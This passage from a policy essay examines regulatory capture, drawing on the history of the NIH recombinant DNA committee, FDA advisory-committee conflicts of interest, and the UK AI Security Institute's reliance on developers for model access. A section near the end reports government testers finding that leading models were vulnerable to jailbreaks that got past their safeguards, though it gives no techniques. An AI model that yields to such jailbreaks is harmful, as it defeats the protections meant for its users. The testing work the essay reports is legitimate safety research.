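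The Commission must also be willing to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, so the groups evidently did not take that support for granted. Recalling a model would affect every European business that relied on it and could provoke a dispute with the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The office's experts can recommend a recall, but senior politicians would probably want a say.

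## Does dependence on the field being overseen lead to capture?

The EU's scientific panel excludes anyone who works for an AI developer. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but it shuts out many of the people who know the newest models best. The people who understand a new technology usually build it, rely on grants to study it, or hope for a job with a company that makes it. A government that excludes all of them gets less informed advice, but the advice they give may favor their own interests.

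A tie of this kind makes bias possible, but documenting bias requires evidence that advisers judged differently because of their ties. Capture, in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense, also requires that the field worked to turn policy away from the public interest. The RAC and the FDA's advisory committees are good places to look for bias and capture, because historians have studied the RAC's papers for decades and the FDA records how individual members vote.

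### Who defined the danger

NIH paid for much of the research that the RAC oversaw, and many of the committee's early members were biologists from the field. Donald Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, while it wrote and then relaxed the Guidelines. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes basic scientists of the time as largely self-regulating and united by a belief in their right to govern their own work.

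Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher who later sat on the RAC, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists had reduced a broad public question to a narrow technical one. The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. The remaining concern was that a modified microbe might escape and make someone ill, a risk that better containment could reduce. Biologists were the natural authorities on containment, but they would have had no special standing in a debate about who should control the technology or what it was for.

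The historian Susan Wright goes further in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), arguing that the United States and Britain settled the issue through "the exertion of social interests" and not by solving the technical problems. These included the interests of governments, multinational companies, new genetic engineering firms and the scientists themselves.

Some of Wright's best evidence concerns a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts assessed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants all believed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics. Supporters of looser rules emphasized this letter. But participants were less sure they could rule out another danger, that K-12 might pass foreign DNA to hardier wild bacteria, and some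 wrote to NIH to say so.

### The evidence behind the looser rules

Fredrickson and other defenders of NIH replied that the agency relaxed the rules because no evidence of danger had appeared. When volunteers swallowed K-12, the bacteria usually died out within days. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, which made a bacterium less likely to produce a working animal protein by accident.

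NIH also tested the danger directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus. Critics pointed out that some of the purified DNA infected mice when the researchers injected it, and that one virus could not represent every hazard. Both criticisms were fair, but the experiment could have revealed a serious danger and did not.

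The RAC also resisted pressure from researchers at least once. In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines voluntary, but the following year the RAC kept them compulsory for NIH-funded work. In 1975, dozens of biologists had protested that a draft of the Guidelines was weaker than the Asilomar recommendations, and the RAC had tightened it. Scientists disagreed about how strict the Guidelines should be, which makes it harder to say what a committee captured by them would have done.

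### Cambridge decides for itself

In 1976, a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave people with no stake in the research a chance to judge it. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest level of physical containment. Some of its own biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a frequent critic of the university, called public hearings. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on such experiments for three months, and it later extended the pause.

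The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of them a molecular biologist. They included an engineer, a doctor, a heating oil businessman, a nun who worked as a nurse, and Krimsky. The board spent about 100 hours on the subject and staged a mock trial in which scientists on opposing sides questioned each other.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, with extra precautions such as more monitoring and a city biohazards committee. The council made the recommendations law in February. The ordinance applied to everyone in Cambridge, so the residents had extended the rules to companies that took no NIH money, which NIH had not covered.

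The result is evidence that people who did not depend on NIH could also find its approach acceptable. But the residents learned the science from scientists, and the city had asked them about health and safety. Their agreement with NIH is therefore little evidence for or against Krimsky's complaint that containment was too narrow a question.

The RAC soon came under pressure to include outsiders too. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, enlarged the committee to 25 members and reserved seats for people with knowledge of subjects such as law, public health and the environment. Krimsky joined soon afterwards. The enlarged committee continued to relax the rules. The new members may have found the evidence convincing, or they may have been too few to win a vote.

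### Was the RAC captured?

Policy moved towards what researchers and companies wanted, and there is evidence that they worked to bring this about. Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, coordinated a campaign against the bills that Congress considered in 1977. Wright cites minutes of two meetings, in October 1978 and May 1979, between health department officials and representatives of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association.

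The case for capture fails because it does not show that looser rules went against the public interest. The RAC's job was to assess hazards and advise on how to contain them, and looser rules were consistent with that job if the hazards were small. Nobody has traced an outbreak to a K-12 experiment in the five decades since. This does not refute Wright, because interest groups can lobby for a policy that the evidence also supports, but it means that their lobbying alone does not prove capture.

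Evidence of capture is more likely to be found in how NIH enforced the rules. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, a briefing for the campaign group Third World Network, argues that NIH was reluctant to punish institutions it had funded for decades because doing so would cast doubt on its own choice of grantees. According to Hammond, NIH had never ended an institution's funding for recombinant DNA work, even where a local biosafety committee had not met for years. Martin Cline's penalty does not contradict this, because it fell on one researcher rather than an institution.

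A regulator that regularly overlooks breaches by the people it funds would fit the definition of weak capture. Hammond documents the opportunity for capture well, showing that many experts on the RAC held NIH grants or worked for institutions that did. But a shortage of inspectors could also explain why NIH punished so few breaches. Letters or minutes showing that officials decided to spare a university would be much better evidence of capture than the small number of penalties.

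Krimsky's complaint is better supported than the charge of capture. Scientists did narrow the question, starting at Asilomar, before NIH had issued any rules. People who depend on a field can shape a decision most at this early stage, when they choose what everyone else will debate.

### Money and votes at the FDA

Unlike the RAC's history, the records of the FDA's drug committees include thousands of votes by experts with and without financial ties. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared the financial interests that members reported with how they voted. The data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to estimate how each kind of tie changed the odds of voting for the sponsor, the company whose drug was under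 review.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 times | 0.03 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 0.005 |

Odds can make a difference look larger than it is. Suppose 60% of members with no ties vote for the sponsor. The first figure in the table would raise that share to about 69%, and the last to about 88%.

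The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that members who received speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties. Members who worked for several companies may have had less reason to please any one of them, much as OTA gained nothing by favouring one committee chair.

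However, a rough calculation from the published results suggests that the difference between members with one tie (1.49) and members with several (1.16) could easily be due to chance. The estimate for members with several ties is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.75. The estimate for advisory boards is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15.

The study cannot show that money changed anyone's mind either, because companies may hire experts who already like their drugs. But two earlier studies detected no significant link between ties and votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* reports little significant evidence that members voted in their financial interests, and finds that level of expertise and links to advocacy groups were better predictors of votes.

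Biased votes also need not change a committee's decision. About 13% of the participants at a typical meeting had a conflict of interest. When researchers recounted the votes from one set of drug meetings without the members who had conflicts, the majority stayed the same every time. So there is reasonable evidence that experts tied to a single company are modestly biased, but not that drug companies captured the committees.

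### What AI institutes depend on

AI institutes depend on companies more heavily than the FDA's committees do, because most can test models only if the companies agree to give them access. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute temporarily lost some of this access because of a government request, not a company's displeasure. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

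On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, reports that the UK institute would not get to test them, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. An unnamed American official said the companies were American and this was the policy for every new frontier model. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

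The Trump administration soon dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. Nothing suggests that the interruption was punishment for an unwelcome result. But the institute's staff now know that they can lose access, which gives them a reason to avoid offending either the companies or the White House.

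People also move between government and the companies. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister whether it was enough for Matt Clifford to stand aside from decisions that affected Anthropic. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and then joined Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. Testers who hope to work for a company might be gentler with it, or they might try to impress it with a hard test. No published evidence shows which motive is stronger.

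Joint research creates a subtler tie. In December 2025 the institute agreed to work with Google DeepMind on subjects including monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Such projects give public researchers tools and ideas they could not get elsewhere, but they also turn a company's staff into colleagues and co-authors, who are harder to criticise.

### Findings that embarrassed a developer

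If these ties had already led to capture, the institute would be unlikely to publish results that companies disliked. Its record on this is fairly good. In May 2024 it reported that five leading models were all highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. But it identified the models only by colour, which spared their developers from being named.

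Six months later the institute and its American counterpart did name a model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past its safeguards in most of the cases they tried. Anthropic continued to supply models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

These results are evidence against capture, but not the strongest kind, because a company can fix a weakness and then cite the test as proof that it behaves responsibly. It would lose far more if the institute publicly advised it to cancel or delay a release, which the institute does not seem to have done. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports was bolder, though Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could show.

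Outsiders could look for bias more systematically. The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, so criticising them does not endanger its access. If its reports on those models were consistently harsher than its reports on closed models with similar weaknesses, that would suggest that dependence on access was softening its language. Comparing early drafts with published reports would provide even better evidence. Until someone does this work, the institute's critics can show only that it has an opportunity for bias, whereas the FDA's critics have at least some evidence of bias.

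### Which remedies have been tested

| Remedy | Best test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Laboratory experiments | Can make biased advice worse |
| Recusal or exclusion | A change in the law on FDA committees | Fewer conflicts, but less expertise |
| Mixed membership | Experience of the RAC, Cambridge and the FDA | No clear test of its effect on bias |
| Guaranteed access | EU powers in force since August 2026 | Too early to judge |
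| Right to publish | None for AI testing | Unknown |

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy and helps outsiders investigate, but it does not remove the conflict. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Government experts have reputations to protect, so the effect may be smaller among them.

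Recusal goes further, if officials insist on it. The FDA has often granted waivers that let advisory committee members with conflicts vote. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* examined 34 meetings of the agency's committee on gastrointestinal drugs and found that every member with a conflict had received a waiver. About a third of votes involved a conflict in the decade to 2005, compared with 8% in the next five years, during which Congress tightened the rules.

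*Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* describes a sharp drop in members' average expertise after this reform effectively excluded people with financial conflicts. Pham-Kanter's results point to a narrower rule, under which officials would exclude people tied only to the company under review and be more lenient with those who work for several. For AI, such a rule would apply most clearly to a tester who still holds shares in one developer. Selling the shares would remove that conflict, so officials could keep the tester.

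Members of the public can have ties of their own, so adding them is less of a safeguard than it sounds. Hammond complains that universities often fill the public seats on biosafety committees with their own retired professors. The FDA includes patient and consumer representatives on its committees, and *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Genevieve Kanter, formerly Pham-Kanter, and Mankowitz, 2026) studied their links to advocacy groups.

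Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one such representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often did not mention these affiliations at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form may be part of the reason, because it covers such ties under the heading "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes, so their figures show only the opportunity for influence.

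Personal ethics rules cannot remove testers' fear that a frank report will lose them access to a company's next model. Guaranteed access would reduce that fear, because the company would have to supply the model whatever the testers had written. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a government promise, made before the institute was renamed in February 2025, to give it a statutory footing. This was meant to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, which falls short of a right to their models.

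Britain still did not have the law when MPs returned to the subject in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It also notes that most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch there late or not at all, especially if the US government had told it to keep the model in the United States.

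Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose widening the institute's work so that it relies less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms grow, partly by developing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, and that it help set the standards those firms must meet to win government contracts. This would give the institute a purpose that no AI developer could take away, but it could also recreate NIH's difficulty, because the institute would be promoting an industry while judging whether its work was good enough.

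A right to publish would matter most when a result is unwelcome. The contract could let a company ask the testers to remove dangerous details or trade secrets, but leave the final decision to the testers or an independent referee. The testers could publish their overall judgement even if the company objected. No AI institute is known to have such a right against both the companies and its own government. The American centre needed protection from its government when the White House stopped its reports.

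In an experiment in Gujarat, pollution auditors became more honest when factories no longer chose or paid them and someone else repeated some of their measurements. This remedy has the best experimental support, but few people have proposed it for AI institutes. The AI Security Institute already gets its budget from the Treasury, but nobody routinely repeats its tests of unreleased models. A second team with the same access could repeat the tests on a sample of those models, which would also show how much the results depend on who does the testing.
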